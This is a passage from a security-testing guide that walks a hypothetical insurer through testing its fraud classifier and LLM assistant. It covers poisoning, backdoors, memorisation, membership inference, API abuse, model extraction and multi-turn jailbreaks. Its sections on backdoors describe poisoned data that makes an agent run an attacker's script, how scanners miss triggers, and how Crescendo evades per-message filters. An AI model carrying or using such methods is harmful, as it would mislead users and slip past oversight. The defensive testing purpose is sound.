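Fraud teams also need to check that the attack changed the input, because many of them use models built from decision trees. Such a model has no gradient for a gradient attack to follow, so the attack returns the original input. Zeng and colleagues therefore do not count these runs as evidence of robustness. An insurer that overlooked this would measure 90 per cent detection both before and after the attack.

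### Whether evasion matters in practice

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that actual attackers use simple tactics against systems that rely on machine learning, and that security staff have therefore given low priority to defences against sophisticated attacks. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) applies the argument to network intrusion detectors, where outsiders lack access to the gradients and cannot easily send queries. Raff and colleagues observe that malware authors can likewise disguise their programs with ready-made packing tools.

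Raff and colleagues also calculate when it is worthwhile to make a model robust. Let A be the model's accuracy, p the share of its inputs that are attacks, and z the accuracy lost by making it robust. If all errors are equally harmful, the robust model is worthwhile only when z is less than A × p. For a model with 95 per cent accuracy and attacks in 1 per cent of its inputs, the acceptable loss is 0.95 percentage points, before counting the extra cost of training. This limit depends heavily on the assumption that all errors are equally harmful. If a successful attack is ten times as harmful as an ordinary error, the acceptable loss under their starting equation is about 8.7 percentage points.

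The Gmail experiment is a counterexample to the claim that attackers always have an easier route than fooling a model. Nasr and colleagues argue that fooling the router was easier than disguising malware from a specialised scanner. They showed that the attack was possible, not that criminals had used it.

The two sides disagree less about fraud than their titles suggest. Raff and colleagues rate evasion as realistic when the attacker has partial knowledge or none, and they consider a customer-facing fraud model a likelier target than an internal one. They mainly object to the expense of robust models, and testing an existing model costs far less. Simple tactics can also be evasion, as the two bicycle claims were.

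The insurer should start with the tricks its handlers and investigators have seen, then use automated search to look for worse ones. If the known tricks alone reduce detection from 90 to 60 per cent, people with no technical skill can exploit most of the weakness, and the insurer should fix that before addressing gradient-based attacks.

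## Testing training data and its pipeline

An evasion test examines the fraud classifier as it is, but an attacker can also create a new weakness by tampering with the training data. That data includes addresses, household finances and the findings of fraud investigations, and a trained model can reveal some of it. Testers therefore need to check whether bad data can get into the training set and whether private data can leak from the model. These problems are largely independent, because strict control over who may edit the training data does not stop a model from memorising it.

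### Who can write at each step

Suppose the insurer starts a second project, a language model that drafts letters to customers. The insurer downloads a small model from a public repository and fine-tunes it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. The data for the classifier and the letter model passes through six steps.

| Step | What happens at the insurer | Who can write |
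|---|---|---|
| Collection | Claims arrive through the website and the broker API | Policyholders, brokers, claims handlers |
| Labelling | Investigators mark some claims as fraudulent, and software labels the rest honest | Investigators, and anyone whose false claim goes unnoticed |
| Storage | A nightly job copies claims into a training store | Data engineers, database administrators, the job's own account |
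| Training | A program trains the classifier on the stored claims | Data scientists, and the developers of any open-source library the program uses |
| Fine-tuning | Staff and contractors write sample letters for the letter model | Those writers, and whoever trained the downloaded model |
| Registry | A store holds finished models, and the release pipeline takes the live version from it | Data scientists, the pipeline's account |

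Outsiders appear in the first two rows because the insurer cannot run its business without them. Data scientists also work with real customer data, which software developers normally avoid, so OWASP's *General controls* recommends extending security measures to the data scientists' development environment.

Almost anyone can add text to the data collected for a language model trained on the public web. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a comment posted under a web page would end up in training data. They found comment sections on 3.4 per cent of the pages they sampled. In a simulation, 71.9 per cent of planted comments survived the extraction of text from the page, and 5.5 per cent of those then passed the usual quality filters. Multiplying these figures gives a success rate of about 0.13 per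 cent, so an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the final data. The estimate assumes an attacker can comment on every page that has a comment section, although some sites require an account. Text planted in automated advertisements did not get through, because it does not appear in the text that crawlers save.

### Poisoning and backdoors

Some data poisoning makes a model perform worse on all kinds of input. Poisoning that plants a backdoor is harder to notice, because the model behaves normally until its input contains a trigger the attacker chose. In the insurer's classifier, the trigger could be a bicycle claim filed exactly nine days after the damage, which would get a low fraud score whatever its other figures were.

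*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that an attacker needs about as many poisoned documents to compromise a large language model as a small one. Researchers had assumed that the attacker must control some percentage of the training data, which would make the largest models the hardest to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger and then gibberish. With 250 such documents, but not with 100, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, although the largest had seen more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. For the largest model, the poison made up 0.00016 per cent of the training text. The number of poisoned examples also mattered much more than their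 share in fine-tuning.

Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach, and a model with 13 billion parameters is small by current standards. Souly and colleagues also did not check whether their backdoors would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether poisoned training data could make an agent issue a command that downloads and runs a script from an attacker's server. Their poisoned documents resembled ordinary technical notes and stated that a certain trigger calls for this command. The researchers trained models on this data, then turned them into agents using only clean data. One trigger was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which a user's own request could easily include. With this trigger and 0.1 per cent of the training data poisoned, the largest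 agent, with 4 billion parameters, issued the command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7 per cent of the test prompts. With a rare character string as the trigger, the figure was 10.5 per cent.

That 0.1 per cent was about 500,000 documents. In a single training run with 2,500 documents and the rare trigger, the rate was 1.4 per cent. The figure of 250 therefore should not be applied to harmful actions by a finished agent, which seem to require far more poisoned documents.

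Later training on clean data sometimes removes a backdoor. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), poisoning 90 of 4,500 refusal examples (2 per cent) made over 90 per cent of triggered attacks succeed, but a later round of clean preference training deactivated the backdoor. The same kind of training left Hu and colleagues' backdoor almost unchanged. The evidence on model size is also mixed. Hu and colleagues' backdoor grew stronger in larger models, but when Graf and colleagues taught models to prefer one brand over another, larger models lost more of the preference in later training. A buyer therefore cannot assume that a provider's later training removes the effects of earlier poisoning.

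### Write access and provenance

The simplest test is to log in to a copy of the pipeline under each role in the table and try to make changes that the role should not allow. Testers try to change a label from fraudulent to honest, add a row to the training store, edit the training program and replace a model in the registry. The insurer's coverage matrix includes a yearly attempt to read the training data from ordinary staff accounts but no attempt to change it, so the testers should add one. Policyholders must be able to file claims, so for them testers check what happens to a claim after it is filed. If software labels a claim honest on the day the insurer pays it, a false claim can be used to train the classifier before any investigator has had time to look at it.

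Provenance is the record of where data came from and who has changed it. OWASP treats data provenance and model management as central to the AI supply chain, and recommends tracking versions of code, configuration, training data and models together. To test this, someone outside the team asks for the exact claims used to train the live classifier, with the source and labeller of each. If the team can account for only 39,700 of 40,000 claims, the tester reports the other 300 as a finding.

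A digital signature lets software detect whether a file has changed since its owner signed it. The testers change one label in a signed copy of the training data and try to start the training program, which should not run. They then put an altered model in the registry, followed by an old, validly signed version that the insurer has withdrawn. The release pipeline should reject both.

If the data already contained a false claim when the insurer signed it, the signature is still valid. Likewise, the signature on the downloaded letter model can confirm who published it but not what the publisher trained it on. The model file also needs an ordinary malware scan before anyone opens it, because attackers can hide code in the file that runs as soon as software loads the model, as Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) points out.

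### A poisoning drill

In a poisoning drill, the insurer attacks a copy of its own pipeline to learn how much poisoned data it takes to change the classifier and which checks detect it. The coverage matrix includes one drill a year, with 100 false claims.

1. Copy the pipeline, including its checks, to an environment that cannot reach the live registry.
2. Choose a trigger and a goal. Here, false bicycle claims filed nine days after the damage should get low scores.
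3. File the false claims through a copy of the website, under invented names, and let the software pay and label them. Adding them straight to the training store would skip the checks that a fraudster has to pass.
4. Train five classifiers with the planted claims and five without. Training involves some randomness, so a single pair could differ by chance.
5. Score 500 new false claims that contain the trigger and 500 that do not.
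6. Write down which checks raised an alarm, and repeat with other amounts of poison.

The results might look like this:

| Planted claims | Ordinary false claims caught | False claims with the trigger caught |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 89% |
| 10 | 90% | 86% |
| 30 | 90% | 71% |
| 100 | 89% | 38% |
| 300 | 89% | 12% |

A lone fraudster would gain little from this attack, because he would have to get about 100 false claims paid before the backdoor worked well, and he would already have the money from those. An organised group could plant claims for 20 euros each, which nobody investigates, and then file large ones. The insurer could respond by giving very small claims less weight in training or by auditing a random sample of them before training. The result from Souly and colleagues can't be used to estimate the numbers here, since it concerns language models and this classifier has five input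 fields.

When the drill ends, the testers search the live training store for the invented names, because a leak into the real pipeline would amount to a poisoning attack.

### Comparison with trusted data

At every retraining, the insurer scores its 2,000 verified claims with both the old and new classifiers to look for signs of poisoning. No one who can write to the training data should be able to change these claims, or one intruder could alter both.

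The overall detection rate can stay at 90 per cent while 40 bicycle claims drop from high scores to low ones. The insurer therefore needs a list of the claims whose scores moved most, so that someone can investigate changes like this. It should also keep one old classifier as a permanent reference, because a patient attacker could shift the scores slightly at each retraining and pass every comparison with the previous version.

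Testing a model on trusted data rarely reveals a backdoor, because the data probably doesn't contain the trigger. If one claim in 1,000 happens to match the trigger, the 2,000 verified claims will contain about two matches. Hu and colleagues found the same problem in language models. On standard tests of general ability, their poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5 per cent and the clean model averaged 58.3 per cent.

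### Backdoor scanning

A scanner searches a finished model for a backdoor without knowing the trigger. The Microsoft researchers Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, built one for language models that relies on two observations. Poisoned models tend to memorise the poisoned examples, and a trigger makes a model's output unusually predictable while the rest of the prompt loses influence. The scanner works in four steps:

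1. It gives the model only the formatting that normally precedes a user's message and collects 510 outputs, some of which may repeat training examples.
2. It looks for fragments of text that recur in them.
3. It puts each fragment in front of simple questions and measures whether the model reacts as it would to a trigger.
4. It takes the ten most suspicious fragments and checks whether any of them changes the model's answers substantially.

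The researchers tested the scanner on 41 models with a backdoor that always produces the same sentence. It found 36 of the backdoors and missed five, a miss rate of 12 per cent. In the missed cases, the trigger either never appeared among the recurring fragments or did not rank in the top ten. The scanner also found five of six backdoors that made a model write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but that sample is so small that a scanner that wrongly flagged 20 per cent of clean models would still have about one chance in 18 of passing.

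The miss rate applies only to backdoors like the ones in the test. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tried the scanner's first step on a model whose trigger was a meaning (an obsessive interest in a fictional world) instead of a fixed phrase. Only one of 512 outputs was related to the backdoor. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work out such triggers from a model's internal activity. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings, even though they already knew the bad behaviour. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), the trigger is the length of the input, and an older scanner called BAIT did not detect it.

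Attackers can also adapt to detection methods. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a method that reads part of the trigger from a model's parameters without running the model. The method worked on all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, but on none of the 16 whose creator had prepared for it.

The insurer can scan the letter model because it has the files. A detected backdoor is a good reason to reject the model, but a clean scan rules out little beyond the simplest attacks. These scanners look for phrases in language models, so they don't help with the fraud classifier. The drill and the verified claims remain the main tests for that model.

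### Memorisation and planted canaries

The main concern about private data leaking from a language model is memorisation. *The Secret Sharer* (2018) calls memorisation unintended when a trained model may reveal training data irrelevant to its task. The researchers added one sentence containing a social security number to a collection of financial news and trained a small model on it. The model completed the number when given the start of the sentence and the first few digits.

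To measure the risk, they planted made-up secrets, called canaries, in the training data. The insurer could do this with its letter model:

1. Choose a format with a gap, such as "The adjuster's reference is", followed by six random digits. There are one million possible canaries.
2. Draw several numbers at random and add each sentence to the sample letters, some once and others 4 or 16 times.
3. Train a test model in exactly the same way as the real one.
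4. Calculate how probable the test model finds each of the million possible sentences, and sort them from most to least probable. The position of the planted one is its rank.

The result is a score called exposure:

exposure = log2(number of possible canaries) − log2(rank)

If the planted number has rank 1, exposure is log2(1,000,000) − log2(1), or about 19.9 bits, the maximum for this format. At rank 1,000 it is about 10 bits, and at rank 500,000 it is 1 bit, which is typical of a number the model has never seen. Exposure measures how much the model helps someone guess the secret. A canary with rank 1 may never appear in an ordinary letter, so the testers should separately prompt the model to complete the sentence.

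The result depends heavily on how the testers plant the canaries. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 20-billion-parameter OpenAI model on customers' banking questions. They planted four-digit codes, which have a maximum exposure of 13.3 bits. In every case the model had to produce the code in its answer.

| What the researchers changed | Median exposure |
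|---|---|
| Code also visible in the question, 64 repetitions | Below 1.2 |
| Code missing from the question, 16 repetitions | 13.3 |
| Eight repetitions, all early in training | 3.7 |
| Eight repetitions, all late in training | 13.3 |
| Four repetitions, all other canaries also repeated four times | 3.4 |
| Four repetitions, some other canaries repeated more often | 13.3 |

When the code was visible, the model learned to copy it from the question, so memorising it was unnecessary. The effect of timing reversed when the researchers gradually reduced the size of the training steps, a common practice. They conclude that a low result under one procedure is not enough evidence of low risk under another.

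For the insurer, a claim number that appears in both the handler's notes and the letter is like the visible code. A customer's diagnosis is at much greater risk if the handler added it to the letter from memory, because it is then like the missing code. The test needs both kinds of canary, planted early and late.

### Membership inference

The fraud classifier returns only a score, so nobody can make it output an address from its training data. But the score may reveal whether a particular claim was in that data, because models are often more confident about examples they were trained on. Using such clues to identify training examples is called membership inference. Membership itself can be sensitive. If the insurer trained a model only on claims it had investigated for fraud, anyone who could show that a neighbour's claim was in the data would learn that the neighbour had been investigated.

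A leading method, the Likelihood Ratio Attack (LiRA), trains many copies of the model, called shadow models, some with the record in question and some without it. The tester looks at how large the error on that record is in each group, then asks which group the real model resembles more:

ratio = probability of the observed error if the record was in the data ÷ probability if it was not

A high ratio suggests that the record was in the training data. The tester has to choose a threshold, and average accuracy is a misleading guide to that choice. Suppose an attacker has a list of 100,000 households, 1,000 of which are in the training data.

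| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Members correctly identified | 60% (600) | 5% (50) |
| Non-members wrongly identified | 10% (9,900) | 0.01% (about 10) |
| Share of identifications that are right | 6% | 83% |

Almost everyone Attack A flags is a non-member, so the attacker learns little about any one household, even though the attack looks better on average. Attack B exposes 50 households with good confidence. Testers therefore set a very low false-positive rate, such as 0.01 per cent, and report how many members the attack identifies at that rate.

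Recent research suggests that membership inference results are less alarming than a headline figure might imply, and that the test takes more computation. *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025) found that attacks improve with more shadow models. LiRA performs best with many, but a rival method may be better with about 16. *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026) notes that LiRA typically needs dozens of shadow models, which is impractical for large models. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) concludes that earlier work overstated the attack's effectiveness. LiRA's identifications are correct far less often when few of the tested records were in the training data and developers have taken standard steps against overfitting (learning the training examples too closely).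 According to the study, LiRA is still useful for ranking records by how exposed they are.

This suits the insurer because its classifier is small enough to train 64 copies overnight. The ranking would show which claims stand out, perhaps a stolen harp or a household with 19 earlier claims. The insurer could remove those claims or make their figures less precise, then repeat the test. Outsiders would do worse than the insurer's own testers because they never see the fraud score.

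### Poisoned retrieval stores

A document planted in a retrieval store can affect answers without any training, as soon as a search returns it. A false statement in the document is enough to do this, even without hidden instructions like those in the prompt-injection tests.

Every paid claim enters the insurer's store, so a policyholder with a damp-rotted carpet could first make a small, honest claim and attach a letter stating that the insurer confirmed on 3 February that his policy covers gradual damp. He could then claim for the carpet in June. If the access rules work, the letter can affect only his own later claims and the handlers who work on them, but that still includes the carpet claim.

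OWASP advises testers to add such a document by a route that an attacker could really use and measure how far the answers shift. It also recommends forging details such as the author or date. The insurer's testers could upload the letter with a small claim on a copy of the system, wait for the file to enter the store, and then submit 50 claims for excluded damage, ten times each:

| Content of the store | Wrongful approvals in 500 trials |
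|---|---|
| No letter | 4 |
| Letter, with the customer as author | 45 |
| Letter, with "claims department" as forged author | 120 |

Without the first row, the testers could not tell how many of the 45 approvals the letter caused. The third row shows that the assistant gives more weight to a field that an outsider can fill in. The insurer's own code should set that field, and the assistant should take statements about cover only from the policy documents. After these changes, the testers run the same trials again.

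### The rented language model

The insurer did not train the language model behind its claims assistant and cannot see the model's training data or parameters, so it cannot run the drill, the canary test, or the scanner. Microsoft states that the scanner does not work on models available only through an API.

Guessing the trigger is impractical. Language models divide text into fragments called tokens, and Bullwinkel and colleagues note that many vocabularies exceed 32,000 of them. With a vocabulary of 32,000, a three-token trigger has about 33 trillion possibilities, which would take about 90,000 years to test at a million a day. Part of a trigger often works too, which shortens the search, but the insurer would also have to recognise the bad behaviour when it appeared.

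The insurer can still run the same few hundred claims through every new version and examine any answers that change. It can also put invented reference numbers into test conversations and, months later, ask a new version to complete them. If the model completes them, the provider has trained on the insurer's data, but if it fails, the insurer has learned little, because it cannot calculate a rank without the probabilities. The most valuable test is to assume that the backdoor exists and use the forged tool calls from the application logic tests to see what the payment code would do if a trigger took over the model. Hu and colleagues likewise recommend checking an agent's actions before they run, because no one can guarantee clean training data.

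For the rest, the insurer has to ask the provider:

- Which sources did the training data come from, and which of them can the public edit?
- Who can change the fine-tuning data and the finished model, and what would reveal a change?
- Has anyone planted backdoors in a test copy to see how many the provider's scanner misses?
- How did the provider test for memorisation, and did the canaries include secrets missing from the input?
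- Does the provider train on the insurer's prompts and claim files?

Even complete answers from the provider would leave the main uncertainty, because no one there can read all the training data and every known scanner misses some backdoors. The insurer could switch to a downloadable model, as it did for the letters. It could then scan the files and decide when to change versions, but it would have to run the model itself and would usually know no more about the original training data. The coverage matrix should therefore still list planted data in the rented model as "untested", with the provider's answers attached and the name of the manager who accepted the risk.

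## Testing APIs for access, cost and model copying

The insurer can use its rented language model only through the provider's API, and brokers track their clients' claims through the insurer's own API. An attacker can misuse either API to read private records, run up a bill or learn how a model makes its decisions.

### Exposed, consumed and internal APIs

Control AIS-08 in the AICM requires organisations to secure their APIs and to review the measures at least once a year and after significant changes. The control does not distinguish between kinds of API, but the auditors' checks for different roles fit the insurer's APIs fairly well:

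- The insurer exposes the broker API and the API behind its chat window to outsiders. The Cloud Security Alliance's checks for application providers cover user authentication, key management, rate limits and attacks through the user's browser.
- It consumes the APIs of the language model provider and the bank. Here the alliance's checks for AI customers are closest. They cover key management, authorisation and risks in the API's supply chain.
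- Internal APIs connect its own components, such as the application logic and the fraud classifier. For service providers that connect models, the alliance tells auditors to look for monitoring, protection at runtime and regular replacement of keys.

The alliance also advises developers to use penetration tests and fuzzing and to log API access. Only the alliance's AIS-08 checks for model providers cover model theft, which gives the insurer another reason to apply those checks to its classifier. None of the five sets includes a spending limit, although the alliance wants cloud providers to set default quotas.

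### Access tests

Testers first need a complete list of endpoints, the addresses at which an API accepts particular requests. The Cloud Security Alliance's *API Security in the AI Era* warns of undocumented endpoints, outdated ones that still work and ones that nobody owns. The insurer's testers should therefore compare the documentation with the code and records of real traffic.

They then check that every endpoint rejects calls made with no login, with an expired login, and with a valid login of the wrong kind, such as a customer's login on a broker endpoint.

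A broker with a valid login may be able to open another broker's claims. The testers create accounts for two fictional brokers and file a claim under the second. They then log in as the first and try to read, change and delete the claim and download its invoice, because developers may have protected some of these operations and forgotten others. Searches and exports need the same test. The API has to check ownership even when claim numbers are long, random and hard to guess, because the numbers appear in emails and on invoices. The testers should also read the API's whole response, since it may include fields that the website never displays, such as the fraud score.

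The testers look for leaked keys in the source code and its history, the logs, and the scripts that the website sends to browsers. They can plant a decoy key in a copy of the code to see whether the insurer's scanner finds it. They can also revoke a test key and time how long it keeps working.

Finally, testers put SQL commands into every parameter, in the field names as well as the values. The reason for testing field names became clear in March 2026.

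### The breach of McKinsey's Lilli

Lilli is an assistant that the consulting firm McKinsey built so its staff could search its research. CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform* describes how the startup's AI agent broke into it. The agent found public documentation for more than 200 endpoints, 22 of which required no login. One of the 22 saved users' searches in a database. Lilli's software kept the values in each request separate from the database query but pasted the field names directly into it. The agent noticed those names in error messages and refined its attack over 15 attempts until live data came back. It then exploited a missing ownership check to read individual employees' search histories.

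CodeWall reports that the flaw exposed 46.5 million chat messages and 728,000 files. It also says an attacker could have rewritten Lilli's standing instructions, because they were in the same database.

McKinsey told The Stack that it fixed the flaw within hours of confirming it. The company said its investigation, supported by an outside forensics firm, found no evidence that the researcher or any other unauthorised party had accessed client data. Both accounts could be true, since CodeWall counted what its agent could reach and says it opened only what it needed to confirm each flaw. D'Angelo notes in *McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure* that the exact attack inputs are not public, so outsiders cannot check every detail.

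CodeWall's founder told The Stack that outside penetration tests had missed the flaw for more than two years, and that a widely used web scanner had also missed it. He sells a competing product, but a test that varies only the values would have missed it. The attack took two hours and $20 worth of tokens, so the insurer should expect attackers to try all its endpoints.

Databases generally cannot receive a field name separately from the query, so the code should accept only names on a fixed list. The insurer's testers can send a name not on the list and check that the code rejects it. They should also try to change the assistant's standing instructions using the API's database account, and the attempt should fail.

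### Cost attacks and the limits that stop them

Suppose the insurer lets brokers use the claims assistant through the broker API. Someone with a stolen login sends 20 requests a second, each worded to produce an answer of 8,000 tokens, and the provider charges 10 dollars per million output tokens:

20 × 8,000 × 10 ÷ 1,000,000 = 1.60 dollars a second

Over the 86,400 seconds in a day, the attack costs the insurer $138,240. Input tokens cost extra, and an agent may call the model several times for each message.

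The insurer cannot change the price, so it has to limit the number of requests and the length of the answers. The table adds one limit at a time and shows how an attacker could respond.

| Limits in force | What the attacker does | Highest cost per day |
|---|---|---|
| None | Sends 20 requests a second with one key | $138,240 |
| One request every 10 seconds per key | Creates 200 keys under one account | $138,240 |
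| One request every 10 seconds per user, across all keys | Uses one account | $691 |
| The same, with at most 500 tokens per answer | Uses one account | $43 |
| The same | Uses 200 stolen or fake accounts | $8,640 |
| The same, with a total budget of $300 a day | Uses 200 stolen or fake accounts | $300 |

A limit per key is useless if users can create as many keys as they like, and a limit on requests alone counts an 8,000-token answer the same as an 80-token one. Only the total budget sets a maximum regardless of the number of accounts.

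To test the limits cheaply, the testers replace the provider with a small program that returns long answers and counts the tokens. They exceed each limit slightly, first with one key and then with several, and from different network addresses. As with the payment limit, they also send many requests at once. They submit a 300-page PDF to check whether input tokens count toward the budget.

A budget lets an attacker cause an outage, because once the 300 dollars are spent, honest customers can't use the assistant either. The testers should therefore exhaust the budget on purpose and check that staff receive an alarm well before the money runs out and that customers get an ordinary claims form instead of an error message.

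These limits don't help if someone steals the insurer's key to the provider's API, because the thief can call the provider directly. The insurer then depends on the spending cap in its account with the provider. It can test that cap by setting it to five dollars on a spare key and trying to spend six.

### How model extraction works

A fraudster who queried the fraud classifier enough to build a copy could use the copy to practise evading detection, without filing a suspicious claim for each attempt. Policyholders can't easily make a copy, because each query is a real claim. But if the broker API offered a pre-check that told brokers whether a draft claim would go to a human handler, anyone with a broker's key could query the classifier thousands of times without filing a claim.

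What the API returns makes a large difference. Suppose the classifier is a logistic regression, which multiplies each of its five input fields by a weight, adds a constant, and converts the total into a score s between 0 and 1. An attacker who sees the exact score can reverse the last step:

ln(s ÷ (1 − s)) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + w₅x₅ + b

The attacker chose the x values, so only the five weights and the constant b are unknown. Six well-chosen queries give six equations, which are enough to calculate all six numbers and copy the model exactly.

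If the pre-check returns only "automatic" or "handler", each answer contains at most one bit of information, so the attacker has to search for the point where the decision changes. Finding that point to the nearest cent between 0 and 500 euros takes about 16 queries, because each query halves the range. Five such points, with different values in the other fields, determine the whole boundary between the two decisions. Finding all five takes about 80 queries, compared with six when the pre-check returns exact scores, and the attacker still doesn't know the scores. More complicated models take many more queries to copy, but exact scores still help.

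A language model has far too many parameters for this calculation, but its raw scores can still reveal part of its structure. In its last step, a typical model multiplies a list of internal numbers by a fixed table to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. If the list has 4,000 numbers, at most 4,000 of the resulting sets of scores can be mathematically independent, however many an attacker collects. The attacker can therefore find the length of the list by counting the independent sets.

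### Distillation and the dispute over Chinese models

Developers copy a language model's behaviour through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. This requires only text, but a large amount of it. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In April the White House made a similar accusation against mostly Chinese actors, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

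In September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI named those three firms, along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI, in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies allege that the six firms took billions of tokens from American models, probably with the Chinese government's awareness, and that distillation is the core of the firms' development strategy. According to the agencies, the firms used proxy services to get around regional restrictions, shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers, and switched routes automatically when a provider blocked them.

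At least one detail in the advisory cannot be right. It lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic released that model in September 2025. This error does not refute the wider accusation, which matches Anthropic's own account.

China's Commerce Ministry called US allegations of AI distillation groundless, according to Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026) in the state-run Global Times. The ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that developers use around the world, including in the United States, and accused Washington of a double standard. ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) reported that a Foreign Ministry spokesperson attributed China's progress to self-reliance.

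Both sides accept distillation itself as a normal method. Anthropic calls it legitimate, and the US agencies accept that too. They object to fake accounts, hidden locations and broken terms of use, so defending the technique does not answer their complaint. The distinction also helps testers, because a provider can more easily check whether an account is genuine than find out what a customer will do with the answers.

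### Copy fidelity and time to detection

The insurer's testers can measure how closely an attacker could copy the pre-check by making a copy themselves. They send queries to the pre-check, train their own model on the answers, and compare it with the original on 10,000 claims that neither model has seen. Fidelity is the share of those claims on which the two agree. The original should send half of the claims to a handler, because if 95 per cent were automatic payments, a worthless copy that always answered "automatic" would score 95 per cent.

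For a classifier more complicated than a logistic regression, the results might look like this:

| Queries | Fidelity with decisions only | Fidelity with exact scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (guessing) | 50% | 50% |
| 100 | 68% | 88% |
| 1,000 | 83% | 97% |
| 10,000 | 94% | 99% |

When the API returns only decisions, the first thousand queries add 33 percentage points, and the next nine thousand add about 1.2 points per thousand. A limit of a few hundred pre-checks per broker would therefore hinder copying much more than a limit of 10,000. The testers should also build some evasive claims against the copy and count how many fool the original, because a fraudster would use it for such claims.

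The other measurement is the time between the first query and the first alarm, but time alone can mislead. Suppose one key sends 1,000 queries an hour and triggers an alarm after six minutes, when the attacker has 100 answers and a copy with 68 per cent fidelity. In a second test, 50 keys each send 20 queries a day and the alarm comes after ten days, when the attacker has 10,000 answers and a copy with 94 per cent fidelity. The insurer should therefore report the copy's fidelity when the alarm went off.

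A realistic test would copy the methods in the US advisory by spreading queries over many accounts and changing route after a block. The agencies also say the Chinese firms check whether a provider has begun to alter its answers, so the testers should try to detect the insurer's countermeasures.

### Telling copying from heavy use

A single extraction query can be identical to a legitimate one, and large customers send many queries. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) notes that heavy business use produces some of the same signals, so high volume alone is weak evidence of extraction. Low volume doesn't rule it out either, since Anthropic's figures work out to about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy office worker could easily reach.

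False alarms are another problem. Suppose 2 of the insurer's 400 brokers are copying the classifier, and a detector flags both but also flags 5 per cent of the honest brokers. It raises about 22 alarms, about 20 of them false.

The objection is strongest against detectors that look at one account at a time. The agencies advise providers to compare usage with the type of subscription, watch for new accounts that immediately use their maximum, and share information with other providers and cloud platforms. The insurer has a better signal in the ratio of pre-checks to filed claims, because honest brokers eventually file most of the claims they pre-check. It should call a broker whose account shows 900 pre-checks and three claims. A careful attacker could send only realistic drafts and file some of them, but those queries would reveal less about the boundary, and each filed claim would create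 a record.

The insurer can test its detector by replaying a month of real broker traffic mixed with the testers' extraction queries, then counting the missed attacks and the honest brokers flagged. The number of false alarms should determine how the insurer responds to suspected copying. With the detector above, subtly altering the answers to suspected copiers, as the US agencies recommend, would give wrong answers to 20 honest brokers. Slowing the account down until someone has spoken to the broker does less damage. Removing exact scores from the API's answers requires no detector, and the testers can confirm the removal with a single request.

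## Testing user interactions

Brokers' software reaches the insurer through an API with a fixed format, but customers can type anything into the chat window, and they make decisions based on the assistant's answers. The user interaction surface is everything a person can say, upload, click or approve, and everything the system shows them. At the insurer, it includes the customer's messages and invoices, the button that accepts a settlement, the assistant's answers, and the screen where a claims handler approves payments above 500 euros.

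### Hostile users, careless users and victims

Testers need to play three kinds of people:

- **A hostile user** wants something he is not entitled to, such as money for excluded damage.
- **A careless user** means no harm but uploads a neighbour's medical letter instead of an invoice, or accepts a settlement without reading it.
- **A victim** sees output that someone else has manipulated. For example, hidden text in an invoice could make the assistant's summary give a handler the wrong cause of damage.

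To test how the system handles careless users, the testers upload the wrong letter, then check whether it enters the retrieval store and whether staff can remove it completely. They also accept a settlement as if by mistake and try to undo it.

Victims rarely notice the manipulation. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 people did realistic tasks with an AI agent, such as choosing the best job candidate, while the researchers attacked the agent. Only 8.6 per cent perceived an attack, and 2.7 per cent identified it correctly. Technical experts were often more susceptible than other people. Security warnings often increased trust in the agent, and the paper recommends warnings that interrupt the work and make checking easy. The insurer could test this by putting a false cause of damage into some summaries on a copy of the system and counting how many handlers open the original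 invoice. It could then add a link to the relevant passage and repeat the test.

### Jailbreaks over many turns

A user trying to jailbreak a model looks for a version of a forbidden request that the model will answer. The user might reword the request, claim authority or present it as role-play. In a single-turn test, the tester sends one such message and judges the answer.

An attacker can spread a request over several turns. Crescendo, an attack that Microsoft researchers first described in 2024, starts with a general question, and each later message goes slightly beyond the model's previous reply. These replies become part of the model's input. A filter that checks messages one at a time may find nothing to block. Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2025) automated the attack and report in *Great, Now Write an Article About That* that it outperformed other jailbreaking techniques by 29 to 61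 per cent on GPT-4 and by 49 to 71 per cent on Gemini-Pro.

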